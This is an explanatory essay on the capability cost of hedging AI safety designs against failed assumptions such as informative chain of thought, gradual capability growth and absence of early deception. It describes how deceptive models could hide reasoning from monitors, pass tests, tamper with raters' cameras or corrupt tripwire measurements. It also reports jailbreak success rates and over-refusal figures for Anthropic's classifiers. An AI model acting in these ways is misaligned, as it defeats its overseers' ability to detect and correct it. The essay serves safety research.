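# The competitiveness cost of hedging AI safety designs against failed assumptions

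## Foundational assumptions and two ways to guard against their failure

Companies that develop advanced AI systems train them to behave acceptably, test them before release, monitor them in use and limit what they may do. A safety design is a particular combination of such measures. Every safety design depends on claims about models or the world, many of which researchers cannot yet establish. Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some try to build designs that would still work if a claim turned out to be false. Others build designs that rely on the claim but sacrifice less performance, and watch for signs that the claim is failing. Much of the disagreement is about how much performance to give up for safety, because a company that gives up a lot may lose its market to one that gives up less.

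Many leading models write out their reasoning at length, in what is known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can, for example, have a second program read that text and flag anything suspicious, then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models, can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning must pass through the text. On easier tasks a model could do without the text, but it often reasons there anyway. Models that cheat in training, for instance, have often written phrases like "Let's hack"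 in their chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues listed several ways the text could stop being informative. If training rewards only correct answers, the text can drift away from readable language. If training also rewards text that looks acceptable, a model may learn to leave the incriminating parts out. New architectures may let a model reason at length in internal numerical states, without words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was reassuring. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor in this way as developers scale them up. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) records a substantial drop in monitorability (how well an observer can tell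 from the written reasoning what a model is doing) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

Suppose the developer wants to use such a model to write and run software inside the company. A hedged design, meaning one that keeps working if a named assumption turns out false, would not rely on the reasoning text. The developer might confine the model to systems where a mistake does little harm and have engineers review every consequential change. These measures still work if the reasoning text turns out to be uninformative, but they make the model less useful and more expensive even when the text is informative.

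An assumption-specific design relies on the assumption and may fail if it is false. Here the developer would give the model wide permissions, rely on the monitor to catch problems, and add a tripwire, which is a measurement with a threshold and a response agreed in advance. The measurement can be inexpensive. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having any capable language model grade the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The agreed response is to switch to a fallback, a safer method or restriction. Korbak and colleagues suggested, for example, returning to an earlier saved version of the model whose reasoning was still readable. Until the tripwire is triggered, the developer needs little more than the monitor and the measurements. The danger is that the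 assumption fails without the measurements detecting it. A model's text can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in its internal activations, and a grader of legibility would give that text the top score. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which the developer bears the burden of the fallback although nothing is wrong.

### Four foundational assumptions

A foundational assumption is a claim about models or the world that must be true for a safety design to work. Four such assumptions recur in the debate.

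- *Written reasoning is informative.* To rest a safety case on this, according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), developers must keep the most advanced systems reasoning in monitorable text, and must also establish that those systems cannot cause a catastrophe without using it.
- *Capabilities grow gradually.* Any plan to learn from small failures needs time between the small failure and the large one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, sketched both possibilities. In one scenario the world economy accelerates over several decades as AI systems take over more of it. In the other, which he called FOOM, a single system passes some threshold and then improves so fast that whoever owns it gains a decisive advantage.
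- *Models do not deceive early*, that is, before their developers have the means to notice. A model that recognised a test and behaved well for its duration would pass. Sam Bowman, in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, reported in April 2025 that there had been essentially no naturally occurring case of a misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. That is evidence about the models of early 2025, and Bowman did not take it as a guarantee for later ones.
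- *Checking is easier than doing.* Developers who train a model on human ratings need the raters to recognise a bad result, even one they could not have produced themselves. Paul Christiano, in *My research methodology* (2021), described how this could fail. People rate plans by watching a predicted video of the outcome, and the model finds a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks better than any real outcome could.

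A design hedged against the failure of one assumption may depend heavily on another. For example, the engineers who review every software change no longer need the model's reasoning to be informative, but they do need to recognise a harmful change. So it means little to call a design "hedged" without naming the assumption it is hedged against.

The assumptions also interact. A tripwire on any of the other three works only if capabilities grow gradually, since measurements taken every few months give no warning of a change that takes a few weeks. A deceptive model could also corrupt the measurements.

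### Assumption-Based Planning

Military planners drew the same distinction decades earlier. James Dewar and three colleagues at RAND, an American non-profit research institute, developed a method called Assumption-Based Planning for the United States Army, which was trying to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, but trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, as it was after the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) proposes starting instead from an existing plan and identifying its assumptions.

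An assumption, in their sense, is a claim about the future on which an organisation's present plans rest. It is important if its negation would force significant changes to those plans. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, the 2002 book that followed the report, renamed such assumptions "load-bearing", which is close to what "foundational" means here. The planner lists the important assumptions, then asks which of them some plausible event could break within the planning period. For each vulnerable one the planner can define three things:

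- a signpost, which is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption's vulnerability is changing;
- a shaping action, which the organisation takes now to influence whether the assumption fails;
- a hedging action, which the organisation takes now to be better prepared if it fails anyway.

Dewar illustrated the difference between shaping and hedging with a driver whose car has been unreliable before an important dinner. Taking the car to the repair shop is shaping, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is hedging.

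A weightier example in the 1993 report is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The case for the platform depended on gas prices staying high. An informal European agreement kept the Soviet share of the market to 35 per cent, but if relations with Moscow thawed, that limit might be dropped and prices might collapse. Shell's planners identified people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, among them Mikhail Gorbachev, and treated their rise as a signpost. Shell also hedged by working to reduce the platform's cost and by declining to buy other oil companies at the high prices of the day. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half of what they had cost six months before. This is a success story told in hindsight, and it leaves out the hedges that companies paid for and never needed.

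In AI, a tripwire is a signpost with an agreed response attached. Developers can also take shaping actions. For example, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. In the paper's experiments, this restored some monitorability to models that had lost it. Hedging, in Dewar's sense, includes both a fully hedged design and the much less demanding step of preparing a fallback and keeping it ready. A developer who relies on an assumption but maintains a tested fallback is therefore already hedging a little, and the two schools differ in how much hedging they would do in advance.

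Dewar and colleagues' rule for when to take a protective action depends on how soon the assumption might fail, how well the planner can foresee the failure, and how long the action takes to have its effect. If warning will come early enough to complete the action, the planner can wait. If it will come too late, the planner should consider acting now. If there will be no warning, waiting is safe only where the action is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. So a developer who needs three months to bring a fallback into service needs a tripwire that gives three months' notice. Most of the disagreement over AI safety designs can be described in terms of this rule. People who expect failures to come without warning, or faster than any fallback can take effect, will want to hedge now.

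The rule works only if the signposts are good, and the RAND researchers thought good ones were hard to find. A signpost has to be both unambiguous and genuine. The researchers worried about deliberate misrepresentation, as when a military opponent sends false messages. This is a minor concern in most business planning, because signposts such as gas prices are not meant to deceive, but it is central for a developer who fears deceptive models.

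They were also wary of hedging against everything. With M vulnerable assumptions there are 2<sup>M</sup> − 1 combinations in which at least one has failed, so the four above give 15. They advised planners to treat each assumption separately unless a particular combination clearly needed attention. They also objected to the common practice of planning for a single worst-case world that contains all the known threats, because when one threat recedes the planner cannot tell which precautions to drop. For the same reason, it seems that anyone who builds hedged designs should record which assumption each burdensome measure guards against.

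None of this shows that the method works. Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's worth, and proposed judging one by whether planners find it useful. AI researchers can borrow the method's vocabulary and timing rule, but they will have to estimate for themselves how assumptions fail.

### The safety tax and three kinds of competitiveness

The capability cost of a safety design is the performance, money, computing power and time that developers give up by adding it to a system. The literature usually calls this the safety tax or alignment tax. markovial's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. "Aligned" here means, roughly, that the system does what its developers intend.

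Counting performance alone, the alignment tax is the share of the unaligned system's performance that the aligned version gives up, from 0 to 1. The entry describes both extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax ("Max Tax" in the entry), aligning the system destroys all its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. The entry describes a tax somewhere between these extremes as more likely. According to the entry, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax: developers and governments can become more willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

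A single figure doesn't show which kind of competitive disadvantage the developer bears, which matters for adoption. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, distinguished three kinds of competitiveness and gave examples that he called "mere hot takes".

A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals. Kokotajlo gives the example of a system that fails this test because it is built to avoid any large impact on the world. It might do well enough in the ordinary economy, but it would be a poor adviser to a leader in a power struggle, since such advice has to have an impact.

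Iterated distillation and amplification trains AI systems to imitate people, then scales them up while trying to keep them aligned. Kokotajlo thought it could be ready reasonably early but would not be cost-competitive, meaning it would cost more than its rivals to build and run.

A system is date-competitive if it is ready as soon as its rivals, or not much later. Kokotajlo thought that training state-of-the-art systems to have human values would lower their performance or raise their price only a little, but would be hard to get right, so the systems would be ready late.

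Which of these matters most depends on the contest. In the FOOM scenario, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. In the gradual scenario, a delay of that length hardly matters, but a modest, permanent handicap in price or quality could be decisive. The developer in the opening case faces all three. Confining the model to low-risk systems reduces performance, engineers' reviews cost money, and holding back a new architecture until someone could monitor its reasoning would cause delay. A rival might be able to exploit one of these handicaps but not another, so two designs with the same total tax can have different prospects.

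### The dispute

Christiano favors designing for the worst case. In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with a model strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, however the empirical facts about neural networks turn out. Christiano also wants the method to be competitive, and rejects a candidate if there is a plausible story in which it is either unsafe or uncompetitive. People drawn to this view would rather not rely on how today's models behave to ensure safety, since the models they worry about do not exist yet.

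The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Anthropic's Bowman are more willing to rely on assumptions that have empirical support. Steinhardt has done worst-case work himself, but he expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible and is more hopeful that many findings about present systems will hold for much more capable ones. Bowman would build many largely independent checks for misalignment and retrain the model whenever a check finds a problem. The plan covers AI systems of roughly human-expert ability, and Bowman expects its main assumptions to start failing beyond that level. Bowman also acknowledges that the plan largely gives up on making highly confident, principled arguments that a system is safe.

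## Why designing for the pessimistic case costs capability

The main reason to design for the worst case is that future models may not behave like today's. Christiano adds that the worst case may be quicker to study, because thinking of one way a method could fail takes less time than establishing how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use very simple imaginary examples, because a method meant to work everywhere has to work in those too.

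### Christiano's method

*My research methodology* describes a loop. Christiano starts from a benchmark, a training method that makes no attempt at alignment, and then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a training method that might produce an aligned model.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method turns out to be unsafe or uncompetitive.
3. Add detail to the story, to check that it contradicts nothing known about the world or about machine learning.
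4. If the story holds up, revise or replace the method. If nobody can find a story, specify the method more precisely and look again.

Human ratings, the simplest candidate, fail because a model can tamper with the cameras the raters use to judge it. Iterated amplification adds AI assistants that point out consequences the raters missed. In Christiano's story of how this could fail, a model has learned how the physical world behaves from a vast amount of video, and can also predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. The assistants cannot pass this knowledge on to the raters, because discovering it took far more computation than any assistant can perform while in use. The developer must either give up this economically valuable knowledge and lose to rivals who use it, or use it and risk approving a plan whose harmful part happens where nobody is looking.

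This story depends on the requirement to be competitive. If safety were the only test, the developer could leave the knowledge unused and iterated amplification would pass, as would a system that does nothing.

Imitative generalisation, the next candidate, searches only among explanations of the data that people can understand with help. Christiano imagined a model that predicts everything by simulating atoms and never needs the concepts people care about. That story is inconsistent, because a computer cannot simulate in atomic detail a world that contains the computer itself. But a milder version, in which the model's concepts are just unfamiliar, seemed possible, so he went back to revising the method. He accepts strange stories as long as they contradict no clear assumption about reality. When every method seems bound to fail, he may add an assumption that rules some stories out, so his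 approach does not hedge against everything. He mentions, for example, the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives this process at 25 to 50 per cent. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, rather than on a proof. The method could still be expensive. Theory might show that the aligned model costs more by a bounded factor, but he thought it really mattered whether the factor was 1.01 or 101, and researchers would have to measure it. If the unaligned model cost $1 billion to train, the extra cost would be $10 million in one case and $100 billion in the other. Developers have measured such overheads for some safeguards already in use,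 but no method yet passes Christiano's test.

### The programme in 2026

Christiano pursued this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and returned there as executive director in August 2026. ARC now hopes to explain how a trained network works, use the explanation to predict the network's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and train against any predicted bad behaviour.

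*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, illustrates the kind of explanation ARC wants with a problem about prime factors. Every whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion. If someone checks 1,000 of them at random and the scores add up to 40, the usual estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator, as ARC uses the term, starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and uses the sample only to correct the scores of the 1,000 numbers checked. Its estimate is 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.00000004. It never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, because a deceptive model might behave well on every test and badly elsewhere.

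This rule gives up evidence that most people would use. ARC conjectures that it can make up the loss. Its matching sampling principle states that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks with that architecture. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on this average. Trained networks are not random, however, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to describe the structure that training adds. It has spent very little time on realistic data, and according to the account, the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to. ARC aims for a "manageable alignment tax", but nobody can yet say whether the overhead would be nearer 1.01 or 101.

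In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. This isn't directly comparable with the 2021 estimate of 25 to 50 per cent, which was for a method that looks sound on paper rather than working tools with a deadline. He also estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He explains in the comments that "break down" means nobody can use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

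The role of ARC's work has changed more than the odds. Christiano now calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan, and he thinks the large majority of alignment research should go into understanding machine learning scientifically. In Dewar's terms this is a hedging action, because ARC prepares for the failure of current methods without asking any developer to give up performance today. Christiano also gives one of the main arguments against it, which is that in the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases existing methods could work in principle and the danger is that developers apply them badly. ARC's theory would do little to prevent that.

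### Which reasons for pessimism justify a cost

An assumption that helps a researcher may be a poor reason for a developer to make a product less capable. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has separated several reasons for assuming the worst that people tend to conflate. Mary Phuong suggested to him that they could be sorted into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to work on the cases where they do. Only the first kind can justify sacrificing capability in a deployed system.

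The clearest reason to design for the pessimistic case is that the model may be an opponent searching for flaws in the safeguards. Suppose ten clever people inspect every action that a misaligned model proposes. Even if they would miss very few harmful actions, the model is looking for one of those few. Closing nine loopholes out of ten achieves little if the model can find the tenth. If a developer is in this position, a design that leaves no loophole can be worth a large loss of capability.

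Training differs from an opponent because it selects a model for scoring well, not for deceiving its developers. If half of the models it might produce are safe, the developer has an even chance of getting a safe one. Pessimism is justified if most of the possible models are unsafe, but how much capability a developer should give up depends on how many are. Shlegeris says he had himself been confusing training with an opponent.

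He also describes many scenarios that are each unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. If there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5 per cent. That supports taking many easy precautions, but hardly a burdensome one against any single scenario. The planning fallacy, people's habit of expecting their plans to go better than they do, is a reason to raise all these probabilities somewhat.

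Two further reasons for designing for the pessimistic case apply only to research. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Some alignment researchers expect to have tools for inspecting a model's internals, but they design training methods that don't need those tools so that they have an alternative. A developer who has the tools would still be foolish not to use them. Everyday products do use encryption designed for the pessimistic case, but only because computers became so fast that encryption barely slows them down.

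The remaining reason concerns where a researcher's effort makes the most difference. If the probability of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle, a little progress changes it about 25 times as much when the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. Researchers who think catastrophe unlikely may therefore choose to work on scenarios worse than the ones they expect. Steinhardt replied that this ignores what other researchers are doing, since a neglected scenario with a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe may be the better choice. Both arguments are about how to allocate research time, so a developer cannot use them to show that a product needs a costly safeguard.

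### Whether the worst case can be solved

Steinhardt's larger objection, made in the comments on Shlegeris's argument, was that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible. In machine learning this is often literally true. If new data may differ from the training data in any way at all, no method can be sure of predicting them. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), which Steinhardt wrote with Percy Liang, gives a method for estimating how often a model will be wrong on new data when nobody has the right answers. This requires some assumption, since the right answers could otherwise be anything. The paper designs for the worst case in nearly everything. The new data need not resemble the old, but certain parts of the data must be statistically independent of each other once the right answer is fixed. Steinhardt later wrote that even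 this assumption was unreasonable, and that the method was far too brittle in practice.

He had a similar expectation of a Redwood project to make language models robust against people trying to provoke bad outputs. He thought that, with the techniques then available, full robustness was impossible and Redwood could not defend a model against even a fairly restricted attacker while keeping good accuracy on ordinary text. He was still glad Redwood was trying, because he expected the attempt to be informative.

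Another commenter replied that it depends on the goal. No algorithm can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but some can guarantee low regret, which means doing not much worse than the best of a fixed set of advisers. For 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts and ten advisers, a standard algorithm makes at most about 34 more errors, on average, than the best adviser, whatever happens. If every adviser is poor, the forecasts will be poor too. The commenter hoped that building a robot that does not deliberately murder its owner would be a similarly sensible goal.

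Christiano's own defence in 2021 was similar. He had described severe misalignment as an extreme and rather strange failure that should be avoidable whatever the empirical facts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected that this description makes the problem sound easier than it is. He argued that almost any strong optimisation produces misalignment by default, and that nobody can currently write down a method that avoids it. Christiano replied by comparing misalignment to a file-unzipping program that starts recording the user's keystrokes when given a malicious file. This may happen by default if programmers take no precautions, but well-written code should prevent it, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. Christiano acknowledged that his belief that misalignment can be avoided in the same way is an intuition, and the work at ARC has not yet confirmed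 it.

A different reply to Steinhardt was that worst-case problems are, if anything, too easy, because exhaustive search is already the best anyone can do in the worst case. Steinhardt replied that a developer needs an acceptable result, and the best result available in the worst case is usually unacceptable. The commenter agreed that, although the best worst-case design is often easier to find than the best average-case one, an acceptable result is at least as hard to reach in the worst case as on average, and usually much harder, because the worst outcome can never be better than the average. The commenter also mentioned an engineering compromise, which is to require good performance in all but a small fraction of cases.

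### Where the cost comes from

The developer from the opening example, who wants a model to write and run software, could choose among three designs. The invented figures below show each design's value to the developer, counting harm as negative and assuming a 90 per cent chance that the model's written reasoning is informative.

| Design | Reasoning informative (90%) | Reasoning uninformative (10%) | Average | Worst case |
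|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the monitor alone | 100 | −200 | 70 | −200 |
| Monitor, with engineers reviewing the riskiest changes | 92 | −40 | 78.8 | −40 |
| Confine the model and review every consequential change | 60 | 50 | 59 | 50 |

A developer who maximises the average adds some review to the monitor. One who looks only at the worst case confines the model, and loses about 20 points on average. The whole loss comes from the more likely case, in which the assumption holds and the confined model is worth 60 instead of 92. Weighted by its probability, the loss in that case is 28.8 points, and the better result when the assumption fails recovers only 9. The developer cannot avoid the loss, because nobody knows in advance whether the assumption holds.

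The choice depends on the probability of failure and the size of the resulting loss. Relying on the monitor alone gives the best average result if the probability is below about 5 per cent, and confinement does if it is above about 26 per cent. If an uninformative chain of thought led to a loss of 2,000 despite the partial review, however, confinement would beat the partial-review design once the probability of failure exceeded about 1.5 per cent. People who fear a catastrophe can therefore favour the hedged design by averaging over very large losses, without needing a worst-case rule.

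A developer who strictly applies the worst-case rule ignores how likely the worst case is. New evidence that raises the chance that a model's reasoning is informative from 90 to 99.9 per cent doesn't change the choice of design, so the developer gains nothing from collecting it. In practice, a hedged design can still include a monitor as an extra check, but the developer cannot relax other safeguards when the monitor detects no problem.

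Designing for the pessimistic case can also rule out entire methods. Christiano's story about iterated amplification centers on a kind of knowledge that a cautious developer could not safely use, however useful it was. The resulting disadvantage can grow over time. An extra review takes roughly the same share of an engineer's day each year, but a developer that rules out a training method falls further behind whenever rivals improve it.

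### The price of robustness

For some simple problems, operations researchers have calculated how much performance planners give up by taking a middle course between planning for the average and planning for the worst. *The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, considers planners who must stay within a limit, such as the capacity of a lorry, but know the relevant quantities only roughly. An older approach assumed that every uncertain quantity would take its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead set a budget, Γ (gamma), for how many may do so together. The plan has no protection when Γ is zero and full protection when Γ equals n, the number of uncertain quantities.

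The resulting plan is certain to stay within the limit if no more than Γ quantities take their worst values, whichever quantities they are. If more do, the plan may still stay within the limit, because other errors will probably go in the planner's favour. When the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of exceeding the limit is at most e<sup>−Γ²/(2n)</sup>. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a tighter bound.

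Their example is a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose from 200 items to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight of 4,000. Each item has an expected weight between 20 and 29, and its actual weight may differ from that by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

| Budget Γ | Chance of exceeding the limit | Best total value | Value given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about half | 5,592 | none |
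| 25.5 | at most 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | at most 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 70.7 | at most 0.00004% | 5,432 | 2.86% |
| 200 | zero | 5,283 | 5.5% |

A planner who can accept a failure rate of about one in 175 gives up 1.54 per cent of the value, while one who insists on certainty gives up more than three times as much. These percentages are small because the errors are small, and they do not carry over to AI. But the shape of the trade-off is encouraging for anyone who wants a partly hedged design, because the planner gets most of the protection by giving up less than a third of the value that certainty would require.

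It depends, however, on the errors being independent. Independent errors tend to cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of the number of items. A planner with 200 items needs a budget of about 34, or 17 per cent of them, to keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent. With 2,000 items, the budget is about 105, or 5 per cent. A shared cause of error removes this advantage. If one faulty scale made every weight wrong by the same percentage, anywhere from −10 to +10, the plan with a budget of 36.8 would exceed the limit more than a third of the time.

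An adversary is worse still, because one who can make all the items heavy will do so, and the same plan will then be about 7 per cent over the limit. The plan is still certain to stay within the limit if the adversary can alter at most 36 items, so the planner must set the budget by what the adversary can do rather than by probability.

Several modest AI safeguards could fail together, because a deceptive model could write harmless-looking reasoning, pass its behavioural tests and give reassuring answers for the same underlying reason. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects failures of monitoring and control methods to be highly correlated. If so, adding more safeguards of the same kind helps much less than the knapsack figures imply, and a developer may have to accept the capability loss from one that works even when the model is deceptive.

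### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads a project at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, a safeguard in case models turn out to deceive. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness. LawZero pursues intelligence and tries to limit the other two. The central component, the Predictor, estimates how probable events are and what an action would lead to. A developer could use it for scientific work or to check the actions of a conventional AI agent. If the agent proposed to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the likely consequences before anyone let it proceed.

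The design gives up much of the standard way of training leading models. Companies train their models as assistants that try to please the user, and reward them when a task succeeds. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches models to care about the consequences of their own outputs, which leads to flattery and to goals that nobody intended. The Predictor therefore never learns to act in the world or to play a part in a conversation. Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares safety designs by the failures they share, notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard approach. It attributes this to the difficulty of proving anything about the safety of neural networks.

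The most important restriction is on feedback. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If training rewarded the predictor for being right, it would favour self-fulfilling predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes LawZero's remedy, consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a prediction never influence how the Predictor is trained. This removes the incentive to manipulate people or conceal information, but it also removes a useful source of feedback, since companies improve their agents by rewarding whatever worked.

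LawZero also changes how the Predictor treats its training text. If a company announced that its product is safe, the training data record only that the company made this announcement on a certain date. The Predictor has to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe. This is meant to let it learn from what people write without adopting their biases and motives, but it adds a step to preparing the data.

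In mid-2026 Bengio's team published a mathematical case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The argument begins by sorting all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in a band fit the training data about equally well. A few in each band may be dangerous. The main result is that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

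Here R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply the fraction by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and therefore useless.

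The team argues that both factors are small. A Predictor whose errors all served some hidden purpose would be very rare among possible Predictors. Training could find one reliably only with a signal that showed when it was getting closer, and the ban on feedback from consequences removes that signal. In Shlegeris's terms, the team wants to ensure that nothing in training works against the developer, and then to argue that bad outcomes are rare among those still possible.

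This result is substantial but conditional. The claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small rests on an argument about the structure of the problem, and the bound cannot confirm that claim. The ban on feedback must also hold in practice. Engineers could reintroduce the forbidden signal by repeatedly revising the Predictor until its deployed forecasts had better effects, even if no single training run contained that signal. Scientist AI no longer relies on capable models happening not to deceive, but it still rests on the assumptions that accurate Predictors are mostly harmless and that their separation from consequences is complete.

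The bound also has no term for performance. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the bound, presents it as a new mathematical framework, and a framework cannot show how a trained Predictor would compare with the leading models. Until recently, the main practical objection was that customers want agents and Scientist AI is not one. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio argued that new research answers this objection. He believes that developers can turn the Predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees, that the design need not cost more than a conventional one, and that it might even be more capable.

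Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also argue that the leading models improve so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. If they are right, it could be performance-competitive and cost-competitive in principle but still not date-competitive. A developer who used the Predictor only to check a conventional agent would lose less, since the agent could keep its usual training. But the developer would need computing power for a second model, and the Predictor would wrongly block some legitimate actions. It would also have to be good enough to foresee the effects of a highly capable agent's actions.

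## What cautious safety measures have cost in practice

Anthropic already uses AI systems to check other AI systems. It runs classifiers alongside its Claude models. These smaller models read a conversation and block anything they classify as dangerous. Anthropic published the costs of its classifiers in 2025 and again in 2026, so they show unusually clearly what a hedge costs and how far engineers can reduce that cost.

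### Computing power and over-refusal

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A design that relies on this training alone assumes that users cannot get around it. Classifiers hedge against that assumption being wrong, because they can block an answer even if a user has persuaded the model to give it. The cost of this hedge is the difference between the model with classifiers and the same model without them.

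The assumption was false for the models Anthropic tested. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried a large set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training, and 86 per cent succeeded. Anthropic reports that 4.4 per cent succeeded when classifiers were added.

The classifiers train on example conversations that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden topics. The list allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another scores the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

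About 180 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the first version of the classifiers, and none found a technique that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But this version refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too cautious to sell. Sharma and colleagues then added many harmless topics to the constitution, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than Claude did without classifiers, and running Claude with it took 23.7 per cent more computation.

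The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, an increase Anthropic described as not statistically significant. But the constitution for this version covered only chemical weapons. Similar classifiers refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic when the constitution also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even with the narrower constitution, the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

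A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that these drawbacks had limited the system's use. It also reported that attackers could disguise a request so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own. The remedy was a single classifier that reads both together, but it needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair. Most of the paper is about reducing that computation.

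The first saving came from using two classifiers in sequence. A small one reads everything and passes about 10 per cent of the traffic to a larger one for the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because each only leads to a check by the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement reduced the computation required by a factor of 5.4. The updated larger classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so much of the saving came from general progress rather than from the two-stage arrangement.

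The larger reduction in computation came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. Because Claude has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no work. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier, and the system combines the two scores. A probe and a classifier share fewer errors than two classifiers do, so the combination catches more attacks. This is some evidence that safeguards of different kinds need not fail together, at least when the adversary is a human user.

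| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

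Anthropic put the final system's overhead at about 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude. This is consistent with the older figure, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent.

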